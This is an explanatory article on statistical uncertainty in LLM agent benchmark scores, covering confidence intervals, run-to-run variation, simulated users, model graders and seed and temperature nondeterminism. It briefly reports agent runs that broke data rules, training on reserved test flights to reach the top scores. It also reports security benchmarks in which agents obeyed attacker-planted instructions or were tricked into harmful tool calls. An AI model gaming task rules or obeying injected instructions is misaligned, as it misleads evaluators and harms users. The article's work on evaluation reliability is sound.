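# 95% confidence intervals for LLM agent benchmark results, and the limits of replicating agent evaluations

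## What is an agent benchmark score, and what does a 95% confidence interval add?

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for measuring how well an AI agent does a certain kind of work, such as repairing software, answering customers or operating a computer. The agent attempts every task, a grading procedure marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and the score is the percentage of successes. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to judge whether a new method improves on an old one. But the score depends partly on chance. The same agent usually gets a somewhat different score when it repeats the benchmark, and its score would also have been different on other tasks of the same kind. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the score that indicates how much chance could have changed it in these ways.

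An agent is a language model (a text-generating program, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude) together with the software that lets the model use tools and act on an environment. The benchmark score depends on both the model and the software.

### One trial, step by step

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) used public data from GitHub, a site where programmers store code and report faults in it, to build *SWE-bench*, a widely used set of software-repair tasks. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) from 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294. Each of these had resolved a reported issue and came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. In each task, the agent receives the text of one issue, which averages 195 words, and a copy of the project from before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines of code. It must then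 change the code to fix the fault.

A trial is one attempt by one agent at one task. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) shows part of an agent's work on SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The agent starts from a prompt that contains instructions, a description of the available commands, the issue text and sometimes a worked demonstration. At each step, the model outputs a short passage of reasoning and one command. In the part shown, a command has just opened the file diophantine.py. The tool result, which the software feeds back to the model as new input, is a section of that file with numbered lines. One branch of the code there applies to every equation of degree above three. The model writes that the code needs a check for equal powers, then gives a command that replaces lines 404 to 407 with a version that has one. The software makes the edit and returns the changed passage,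 and the cycle repeats.

The loop needs a stopping rule. Yang and colleagues capped spending at $4 per task, and the software submitted whatever edits existed when a run reached the cap. In the agent software that Anthropic documents, the loop ends when the model produces output without a tool call. In EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, the model ends the loop by printing a fixed phrase followed by its changes. The prompt, the tools, the handling of earlier messages and the stopping rule make up the harness, which many papers call a scaffold. The same model in a different harness is a different agent and gets its own score.

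A grader then decides whether the trial succeeded. In SWE-bench, the grader is a set of tests. The benchmark software applies the agent's changes to the project and runs the tests that the original fix turned from fail to pass, plus others (a median of 51) that check whether older functions still work. The trial succeeds only if every test passes. The agent's own account of its work does not count. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that reports a booking in its last message. The outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. When tests can't determine success, a second language model or a person may grade the trial.

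### From trials to a percentage

A run is one pass over all the tasks of a benchmark, with one trial per task. Yang and colleagues' agent, using GPT-4 Turbo, solved 286 of the 2,294 tasks, or 12.47%. They label this figure pass@1, as most of the field does. Strictly, pass@1 is the average chance that a single trial solves a task, and the share of tasks solved in one run only estimates it. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) note in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that most researchers run the agent exactly once per task and report the result as pass@1, although single runs of the same agent varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in their own measurements.

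When an agent attempts a task k times, pass@k is the chance that at least one trial succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% chance of success on each trial has about a 42% chance of succeeding in all of three trials (0.75³). Its chance of succeeding at least once in three trials is about 98%. Pass@k is the relevant measure when a programmer can test several proposed fixes and keep the one that works, while pass^k is relevant when a customer wants the right answer every time.

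Pass@k and pass^k can't be calculated from pass@1 alone, because tasks differ in difficulty. For example, an agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does an agent with an even chance on every task. The first agent's pass@3 and pass^3 are also 50%, while the second agent's are 87.5% and 12.5%. Running each agent once would give two scores near 50% and wouldn't reveal this difference.

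### The interval in its simplest form

An agent that solves 350 of 500 tasks scores 70%. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, a subset of SWE-bench that OpenAI released after professional developers had vetted them (*An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, 2025). How far might the agent's 70% score be from its true success rate?

A 95% confidence interval is calculated from the standard error, which is the standard deviation the score would show if someone repeated the whole study many times. For pass/fail results, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error as √(success rate × failure rate / number of tasks). For a score of 70% on 500 tasks, this is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2.0 percentage points. When the number of tasks is large, the scores of repeated studies follow a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations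 of its middle. The 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 4 points on either side of the score, from 66% to 74%.

Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks, because the formula divides by the square root of the number of tasks. With 50 tasks and the same score, the standard error is 6.5 points and the interval runs from 57% to 83%. With 2,000 tasks, the standard error is 1.0 point and the interval is still four points wide.

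In Miller's framework, repeating the study means drawing new tasks at random from a much larger, unseen population of similar tasks. The true value is the agent's success rate over that whole population. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call this generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They distinguish it from benchmark accuracy, which the trade outlet ExecutiveGov summarised as performance on the fixed set of questions alone. An interval for benchmark accuracy is narrower because it excludes variation from the choice of tasks.

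### What the "95%" refers to

The 95% describes how the method performs over many uses. If a thousand teams each drew 500 tasks from the same population, ran the same agent on them and calculated an interval this way, their intervals would differ, and about 950 would contain the true success rate. A team can't tell from the calculation whether its own interval is one of the 950.

The statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced confidence intervals in 1934. He also considered whether one can say that an interval already calculated contains the true value with the stated probability. His answer was "obviously in the negative", as quoted by Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*. The true rate either lies between 66% and 74% or it does not. Morey and colleagues use a deliberately silly procedure to show the difference between how often a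 procedure is right and how confident one can be in a particular interval. The procedure takes two measurements of some quantity. If the first is larger, it gives a range that includes all numbers; otherwise it gives an empty range. It is right half of the time, which makes it a valid 50% confidence procedure, yet anyone who looks at one of its ranges knows for certain whether that range is right.

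For a score like 350 out of 500, this misreading makes little numerical difference. A Bayesian analysis does give a probability that the true success rate lies in one particular range, but it requires an assumption about which rates were plausible beforehand. If it treats all rates as equally plausible, the 95% Bayesian range is also about 66% to 74%.

It is a costlier mistake to expect 95% of repeat scores to land inside the first interval. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* puts the share at 83% for two independent studies with equal standard errors. The second score brings its own luck, so the gap between the two scores has a standard error about 1.4 times as large as either one's. About one repeat in six would therefore fall outside 66% to 74% with nothing amiss. (This holds for repeats with newly drawn tasks. Scores on the same 500 tasks vary less, because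 the luck of the draw is the same each time.)

Both misreadings are common among people with statistical training. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (2026), Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians and teachers of research methods. They found misunderstandings in every group.

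### Random variation and systematic shifts

Lytsy and colleagues state that the long-run guarantee holds only "in the absence of bias". The formula accounts only for random variation, which raises some trial results and lowers others, so its effect on the average shrinks as trials accumulate. A systematic shift moves all the results in the same direction, so more data doesn't reduce it.

Anthropic measured such a shift on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of technical command-line tasks. The agent's score was 6 percentage points lower in the setup with the least computing resources than in the one with the most. An evaluator who used only the setup with the least resources could halve the interval by quadrupling the number of tasks, but would just be estimating the lower score more precisely. Whether a cause adds noise or shifts the score depends partly on the study's design. For example, a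 machine adds noise if it is busy during only some trials, but shifts the score if it is too small for the whole evaluation.

Faulty tasks have the same effect. Anthropic describes Terminal-Bench tasks that asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests checked for it in one particular place. A capable agent can fail such a task repeatedly, which makes the wrong result look reliable.

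It therefore matters whether someone checks a published score with a re-run or a replication. A re-run repeats the evaluation with the same model version, harness, tasks and grader. It can expose a lucky first result, but any shift in the score caused by those components will recur. A replication tests the same claim with an independent setup. For example, Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% of a 300-task subset of SWE-bench with their purpose-built commands and 11.0% with an ordinary Linux shell. A re-run would use their code to check whether the scores again come out at 18% and 11%, within noise. A replication would test whether purpose-built commands help, using different code and perhaps another model. It could produce scores of 30% and 20% and still support the claim.

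### How error bars came to agent evaluation

Researchers first saw clearly that comparisons based on few runs are unreliable in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns by trial and error, often in games or simulated robots. A "run" there means training from scratch. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the random seed, the number that starts a computer's sequence of pseudo-random choices. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the group averages differed significantly on a standard test (p = 0.0016), even though the algorithm was the same. All the papers they reviewed had used five seeds or fewer, according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and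 colleagues (2021) trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, a benchmark on which most earlier papers had reported three or five runs. They concluded that a trustworthy median score required closer to 50 to 100 runs, and that one published ranking of two algorithms may have been the wrong way round. Since few laboratories could do that many runs, they urged researchers to report intervals instead of single numbers. Miller called for the same in language model evaluations in 2024, arguing that the field treated them as contests for the highest number when they are experiments.

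Researchers have been slow to adopt error bars. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes the statistical tools as ready but their adoption as uneven. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which presents a method for building harder agent benchmarks, reports its scores without error bars and explains that the cost of calling the models ruled out runs with additional seeds. Cost is a fair reason for making only one run, but a weaker reason for leaving out the interval, because the calculation for 350 out of 500 needed only the score and the number of tasks.

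## How much do identical runs of the same agent differ, and why?

When an agent repeats a benchmark of 500 tasks, its scores typically have a standard deviation of one to two percentage points. Its results on individual tasks are much less stable. Bjarnason and colleagues ran one agent five times on each task, and on more than a third of the tasks it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Runs differ mainly because the model's output is partly random and each piece of output affects the model's later input. Tools, simulated users and graders can add variation.

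### Ten runs each on the same 500 tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open-weight models. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it trained further as a coding agent, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model from Mistral. They ran each model in two harnesses: nano-agent, a minimal one they wrote themselves, and R2E-Gym, which has more features and was used to train DeepSWE-preview.

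They also used two temperature settings, 0 and the value each model's developers recommended, which was between 0.2 and 1.0. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the model's predictions. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, while higher settings give less probable tokens more of a chance.

Running each of the twelve configurations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified produced 60,000 trials and 1.88 million tool calls. The table gives each configuration's mean score and standard deviation across its ten runs.

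| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

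The variation of 2.2 to 6.0 points between single runs is the gap between the best and worst of the ten runs. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% at its recommended temperature. A developer who got the lowest score before editing the prompt and the highest score afterward could report a five-point improvement even if the edit had no effect. The range tends to widen with more runs, so the standard deviation is better for comparing studies.

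The standard deviation was no smaller at temperature 0 in any of the six pairs, and was larger in four, although temperature 0 should in theory make every run identical. A standard deviation from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter, so this is weak evidence that temperature 0 makes scores noisier. Some of the remaining variation comes from the arithmetic of the computers that run the model. Temperature 0 can also change the average score. DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points in nano-agent, while Devstral-2's score hardly moved.

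The scores don't show most of the variation on individual tasks. At its recommended temperature, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%. Its pass@5 (at least one success in five attempts) was 52.9% and its pass^5 (success in all five) was 15.5%, so five attempts would include both successes and failures on 37.4% of tasks. Devstral-2 in nano-agent had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, which gives a smaller share of mixed results, 27.1%. Retrying helped most for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0, where pass@5 was 24.9 points above pass@1.

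The overall score varies less than this because lucky successes on some tasks offset unlucky failures on others. Tasks that the agent always or never solves also add no variation between runs. If DeepSWE-preview had the same 34.4% chance of solving each task, the standard deviation of its score in R2E-Gym would have been 2.1 points instead of 1.5.

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, three times on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with the proprietary Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main model. It scored 74.0%, 75.5% and 75.5%, a standard deviation of 0.87 points. The model MiniMax-M3, run in a simple open-source harness, varied more on the same tasks, scoring 78.0%, 71.5% and 76.0%. On 100 tasks from another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, the study's four agents had standard deviations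 of 2.08 to 4.00 points.

Some of that increase comes from the smaller number of tasks. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, with a relative standard error of about 52% by Hu and colleagues' own calculation. They found that cost varies too, with Claude Code averaging $0.60 per task in the first run and $0.52 in the third.

With very few tasks, a single odd result can put one agent ahead. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a comparison on five tasks in which one configuration led another by 0.054. The whole lead came from one task, where the gap was 0.300. Jarmak then ran each configuration three times. The gap on that task, which had come from one unusually low score, disappeared, and the overall lead shrank to 0.0035.

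Results can vary less between runs when an agent solves nearly every task. At a 95% success rate on 500 tasks, the standard deviation between runs is at most about 1.0 point if the trials are independent. The figures for models that solve a fifth or a third of the tasks therefore shouldn't be applied unchanged to much stronger models.

### How one token can change the outcome

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. That token is added to the context, the text the model uses to calculate the next probabilities. Once two runs have picked different tokens, their later probabilities differ.

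Identical runs of a chatbot may produce differently worded answers, but identical runs of an agent may also issue different commands, which give the model different tool results to read. After a few steps, the agent may be working on different files in each run.

Bjarnason and colleagues traced this in a task from Django, a Python library for building websites. The agent had to add a method to Paginator, a piece of code that splits long lists into pages. Two runs of Qwen3-32B in nano-agent, both at temperature 0, produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one run continued with a plan to search for the Paginator class and the other with a plan to check the Django source code. The first tool calls then differed:

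- One run searched only inside the file paginator.py. It had the right file, but it later inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the Python syntax, and the trial failed.
- The other run searched the whole directory that contains the file. It went on to examine the code more carefully, found the right place for the method and solved the task.

The example shows how runs can diverge, but it doesn't prove that the wording at token 94 decided the outcome, because the agent made many more choices in each run after that point. To test the effect of the wording, researchers would have to restart the agent many times from each version and compare success rates.

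Most runs diverge even earlier than these two. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at the recommended temperature and 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were 9 and 32. All four positions are within the first 1% of the trial, so temperature 0 delays the divergence but does not prevent it. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify these early differences, but they did not test this by varying task length.

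But a different word doesn't always lead to a different action. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) compared the actions agents took in repeated runs on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one document. The agents had tools to search for documents, retrieve a document's text and submit an answer. Over ten runs per question at temperature 0.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions, GPT-5 used 2.4, Gemini 3 Pro 3.2 and Llama 3.1 70B 4.2, so many runs took exactly the same steps. The tools searched a fixed set of documents and kept no memory of earlier runs, so the differences must have come from the models and the servers running them.

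The agents were less accurate on questions where their actions differed more between runs. When ten runs used at most two different sequences of actions, accuracy was between 82% and 87%, depending on the model. With four or more sequences, it was between 41% and 65%. Much of this gap reflects the difficulty of the questions. Consistent runs can still be wrong, and 61% of Claude's errors were on questions where its runs used at most two sequences.

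Neither experiment shows what happens when an agent fills its context window. Many commonly used harnesses then apply compaction, shortening or summarising earlier messages. This could make runs differ more, if their summaries omit different details that the agent needs later, or less, if summarising removes some of the differences between them. Bjarnason and colleagues used harnesses that keep every message, so their results don't settle which effect is larger.

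### Fifty-two runs on one task

A pass/fail mark hides differences in quality between two successes. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents repeat a single task with a continuous score. The agent had to improve a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, using details such as the airline, route and time. The agent could train the program on 100,000 flights from 2005 and test its changes on another 100,000 from 2006. The final score measured the program's predictions on a million other 2006 flights that the agent never saw.

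The score was the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the program gives a randomly chosen late flight a higher risk of delay than a randomly chosen punctual one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1. The original program scored 0.7148.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka combined three harnesses with two models and ran each of the six resulting agents 52 times, for 312 runs. Excluding runs that broke the task's rules, the agents' average scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456. That spread of 0.0095 is smaller than the typical standard deviation across runs of the same agent, which was 0.0107. Even with scores averaged over three runs, the weaker of two agents with the same model came out ahead in 28% to 44% of the possible draws. Still, every run that followed the rules beat the original program.

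Almost all of this variation came from differences between the programs the agents wrote. Retraining a finished program from scratch changed its score by only about 0.0002, and the limited number of test flights added an uncertainty of about 0.0005. Runs that used more of their computing budget tended to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.55, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). Every run that used less than a quarter of the budget still carried out all 40 experiments it was allowed, but with methods that needed less computation. The extra computation may not have caused the higher scores, since an agent may also use more because its search is going well.

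Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules about data, including the seven highest-scoring runs. Five trained on the 2006 flights that the rules reserved for testing changes, and they scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293. The other five calculated statistics from the whole batch of flights they were making predictions for, so each prediction depended on the other flights in the batch. They scored between 0.7116 and 0.8036. The best run that followed the rules scored 0.7695.

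The agent did not see the hidden flights in any of the ten runs. The five runs that trained on the 2006 data may have made truly better predictions, because they had more examples from the same year as the hidden flights, but the rules prohibited using that data. Including all ten runs raises the typical standard deviation from 0.0107 to 0.0133.

When someone runs an agent several times and keeps the best result, that result is the one most likely to come from a rule violation. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka rejected the rule-breaking runs first, keeping the best of three attempts still raised the median score by 0.0081 over a single attempt. A few runs were enough to find a better program, but not to rank the agents reliably.

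These effect sizes are specific to one task and one dataset. When the researchers scored the same programs on flights from 2007, the typical standard deviation fell to 0.0060 and the spread between the agents' averages to 0.0021, so runs of the same agent still differed more than the agents' averages did. The models also ran on commercial services that can change their software or routing at any time, so the measured variation includes the effects of any such changes during the two days of testing.

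### Tools, timeouts and the network

The environment can also respond differently to the same command. In the flight-delay task, each experiment had a limit of 120 seconds, so a program that takes 118 seconds on a quiet machine might time out on a busy one. The model would then receive an error message instead of a score, and the two runs would diverge as they do after a differing token. A failed download or a changed web page can have the same effect.

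Sometimes a fault ends the trial. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, lost two of 2,625 conversations to infrastructure errors. The score depends partly on whether the evaluator counts such a trial as a failure, repeats it or leaves it out.

Runs can also affect each other. If several trials share a database and one changes a record, the next trial starts from a different state. The runs are then no longer independent, and their scores may vary less or more than those of fresh runs would. Bjarnason and colleagues' standard deviations include any variation from the tools and machines, but their experiment can't separate it from the model's randomness.

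### Simulated users

In some benchmarks, the agent has to talk to a customer played by a second language model, whose output is also partly random. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese customer-service benchmark of this type, reports results for seven models in three areas of business, with standard deviations over three trials ranging from 0.5 to 9.2 points. These figures combine the randomness of the agent with that of the simulated customer, and three trials are too few to estimate any one standard deviation well.

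*DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security benchmark, varied only the temperature of the simulated user. This had little effect on the agents' overall success rate, which was 71.6% at temperature 0, 71.9% at 0.5 and 73.0% at 1.0, with 1,575 trials at each setting. In one area of the benchmark, however, the rate differed by 15 points between the lowest and highest temperatures. The experiment doesn't show how much repeated runs would differ at any one temperature.

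Simulated users also make mistakes that an agent can't overcome, such as inventing the details the agent needs to verify their identity. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), such errors occurred in 12% of the retail conversations that the researchers checked and 13% of the airline ones. Later benchmarks report lower rates. Two customer-service experts found such errors in only 4 of 194 conversations from *τ-Knowledge* (2026), and in *AppWorld-UL* (2026) only 4 of 312 user replies were incorrect. How often the simulated user makes mistakes also depends on its instructions. In *BizAgentBench* (2026), it broke the rules of the conversation in 4 of 50 tasks, but in none after a revised prompt spelled out the order of its actions.

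Changing the model that plays the user can shift the score much further. Jain and Sandhu kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks and tried seven models as the user. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. They ran each task only once with each user model, so run noise contributes to these figures, but with this many tasks it can't plausibly explain a 15-point gap. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that GPT-4o's score as the agent differed by nearly 9 points depending on which of two versions of Claude Sonnet played the user.

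Other benchmarks were less sensitive to the choice of simulated user. Across simulated users, the agent's score ranged from 30.7% to 36.0% in *BizAgentBench* and had a standard deviation of 2.2 points on the main measure in *AppWorld-UL*. If every run uses the same simulated user, that choice shifts the scores systematically and doesn't show up as noise between runs.

The score can stay the same while the task becomes easier. The most common fault Jain and Sandhu found was that the customer gave information before the agent asked for it. This had little effect on the success rate, but in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call on average.

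### Model graders

A language model may grade the same trial differently each time. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with tools and images, measured this variation on its own by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade the same recorded trials three times. The standard deviation of the score was 0.95 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 points for Kimi 2.6. Repeating the whole evaluation three times, with new attempts by the agent, gave standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points, respectively.

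For Kimi 2.6, grading alone thus appears noisier than the whole process that includes it, almost certainly by chance, since there were only three repeats. The figures still suggest that the grader caused a considerable part of the variation. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) found something similar for a model that grades web pages by interacting with them in a browser. Scores were in Elo points, the type of rating used in chess. For pages by Claude Opus 4.7, the standard deviation was 10.4 points when Claude generated new pages and 8.5 when the grader only re-marked the same ones. For Qwen3.7, repeated grading had a standard deviation of 11.4 points and was the largest obstacle to reproducing a score.

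Strict marking rules make the problem worse. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, a trial passes only if it meets all five criteria. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, also requires every relevant item on a marking scheme to pass, so a single changed rating can reverse the verdict. Suppose a scheme has ten items and the grader has an independent 2% chance of changing its rating of each when it marks a trial again. About 18% of the trials that passed the first time would then fail.

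Graders sometimes give different verdicts on the same answers, and estimates of how often this happens vary. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two graders compared pairs of answers to 29 general questions, and about 14% of their verdicts changed on repetition. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 14 graders on two other sets of answers and found them more consistent, with between 92% and 99.5% of individual verdicts matching the one that the same grader gave most often. The two studies used different questions and measures, and neither tested graders on agents' work.

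Repeated grading also can't reveal that a grader is consistently strict or lenient. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, three human experts passed 44 of 100 trials by majority vote, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader passed only 34. When other models graded the full benchmark with the same instructions, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 48.8% to 53.5% with Gemini 3.0 Flash and to 58.5% with Qwen 3.5. These differences are several times larger than the variation between repeated gradings by one model.

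## What can a fixed seed or a temperature of zero guarantee?

A fixed seed makes a program repeat the same pseudo-random choices, and a temperature of 0 removes randomness from token selection. Neither guarantees that an agent will repeat a run, because the model's arithmetic, the tools and the environment can still change. Evaluators who run the model on their own servers can get identical output if they accept slower runs. Even then, a repeatable score isn't necessarily closer to the agent's true success rate.

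### What each seed controls

The same seed always produces the same sequence of pseudo-random numbers. Suppose a model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The software takes the next number in the sequence, which lies between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.6, it picks the first token, between 0.6 and 0.9 the second, and above 0.9 the third. Another run with the same seed picks the same tokens if the probabilities are also the same. If the first probability falls from 60% to 59.99% and the number is 0.59995, the software picks the second token instead of the first.

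Token sampling is only one of the places where an agent evaluation may use a seed:

| Seed | What it fixes | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | The random draws that pick the agent's tokens | The probabilities that the model calculates |
| Task selection | Which tasks the agent gets, and in what order | Everything that happens during a trial |
| Environment | The starting state and any simulated events | Live web pages, timeouts, the agent's own actions |
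| Simulated user | The random draws behind the user's replies | The replies, once the agent writes something different |
| Bootstrap | Which results the computer redraws to calculate an interval | The results themselves |

The bootstrap estimates a confidence interval by repeatedly resampling results the evaluator already has. Because this is an ordinary calculation on stored data, fixing its seed comes closest to a full guarantee. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes re-running a seeded bootstrap under a version of Python older than the software supported. The numbers differed by about 10⁻¹⁵. Under a supported version, all six tables matched byte for byte.

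An environment seed guarantees less. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that it can't keep a web page unchanged or prevent a timeout. They suggest recording and replaying the tools' outputs, though a recording only helps while the agent issues the same commands. *ERRAND* (2026), a study of agent memory, uses a seed to recreate its simulated world but relies on servers that still sample randomly. Re-running the study should therefore reproduce the world and the distribution of results, but not each run's score.

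Researchers often use one seed to control several sources of randomness. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), an experiment on groups of models that exchange opinions, each seed determines the agents' initial opinions, their order, the network that connects them and the token sampling, so differences between seeds combine the effects of all four. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) instead derives separate seeds from a master seed, including one for the choice and order of requests, one for their wording and others for the models' calls. This lets an evaluator keep the requests fixed and vary only the models' random draws.

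### Seeds that are only labels

A paper that reports results for "seeds 1, 2 and 3" may have run the agent three times and used the numbers only as labels. In *MC-EvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that play Minecraft, names such as "seed0" only identify records. Separate fields hold the seeds that set the game world and the agent's randomness. The main comparison uses five agent seeds in a single world, so it doesn't measure how much scores vary between worlds.

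An experiment's settings can also list a seed that never reaches the model. The configuration files behind *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) specified seeds 41 and 42, but neither number appeared in any of the 36 model requests saved for each condition. The repeated runs, at temperature 0, matched exactly. Anyone who took them for two independent runs would calculate a standard deviation of zero and conclude that the agent's results don't vary between runs.

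Unseeded repeats are a valid way to measure run noise, as long as they are independent and the paper describes them correctly. For example, *A Large Language Model-Based Framework for Automated Game Quest Testing* (2026) gives seeds 100 to 109 for the conventional search methods it tested, and states that its language-model method had no seed and varied only through the model's sampling.

Other papers are less clear about what their seeds controlled. *cua-speedrun* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 computer-use tasks with five seeds and reported a score of 90.82% ± 1.79. Only the task seed changed between runs, but the model's sampling probably added to the spread. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) used seed 42 for the agent, the simulated user and the branching of conversations "to ensure determinism across repeated runs". The simulated user ran at temperature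 0.7, so its replies would repeat only if the model's server applied the seed and calculated exactly the same probabilities each time.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't make output identical

The model gives every token a score, and the software divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. At temperature 0, the software instead picks the token with the highest score, so a sampling seed has no random draw to control. Any remaining variation must come from the scores.

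The scores vary because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000. If it added four 4s to 1,000 one at a time, the total would stay at 1,000. If it added the 4s together first, it would get 16, and 1,000 + 16 rounds to 1,020. If this sum were one token's score and another token had a score of 1,010, the other token would score higher only with the first order of addition.

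Real processors keep more digits but have the same problem. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives a Python example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ equals 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) equals 0.1.

Thinking Machines Lab attributes the variation in results mainly to changes in batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. With a large batch, each core of a graphics processor can calculate whole sums by itself. With a small one, the software may split each sum between cores to keep them all busy, then add the partial sums, which changes the order of addition. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which an evaluator can neither see nor control. Many engineers had instead blamed the order in which the cores happen to finish their work, but the lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000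 times on one processor and got exactly the same result each time. A different processor or software version can also change the result.

The effect is usually tiny and changes the output only when two tokens have almost the same score. Thinking Machines Lab asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". At 1,000 tokens, there were 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. An agent's trial is often much longer, which helps explain why scores on SWE-bench Verified also varied at temperature 0.

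Rounding also matters at higher temperatures, because it shifts the probabilities the software uses to sample tokens, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes. A fixed seed then repeats the random numbers but not necessarily the tokens. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) ran two models with seeds on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and warns that batching can still make repeated runs differ. Across three seeds, the standard deviation of the success rate was at most 1.3 points. Results varied more on a measure with fewer cases, where Qwen3.5-9B obeyed instructions planted by an attacker in 57%, 46% and 47% of cases.

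### Hosted models

Most evaluators reach proprietary models through a company's servers. Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, ran five hosted models ten times on each of eight tasks, with settings that should have made them deterministic. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, and no model consistently gave the same outputs or the same accuracy. Atıl and colleagues suspected that this happened because the servers were combining requests from several users, but couldn't check this from outside.

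Their study appeared in December 2025, so it doesn't tell us how current agents behave, and 15% is the largest variation they found, not a typical one. Bounite and Iklassov (2026) report a more recent measurement in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*. They used Agent Security Bench, in which 400 cases test whether an attacker can trick an agent into calling a harmful tool. When they repeated identical runs through commercial interfaces, the verdict changed in 13.8% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. Many of these changes in individual verdicts can cancel out in the total, so the percentages aren't comparable with the 15% variation in accuracy. On 35 cases from another security benchmark, AgentDojo, no outcomes changed for either Gemini model, while ten changed for K2-Horizon-375B.

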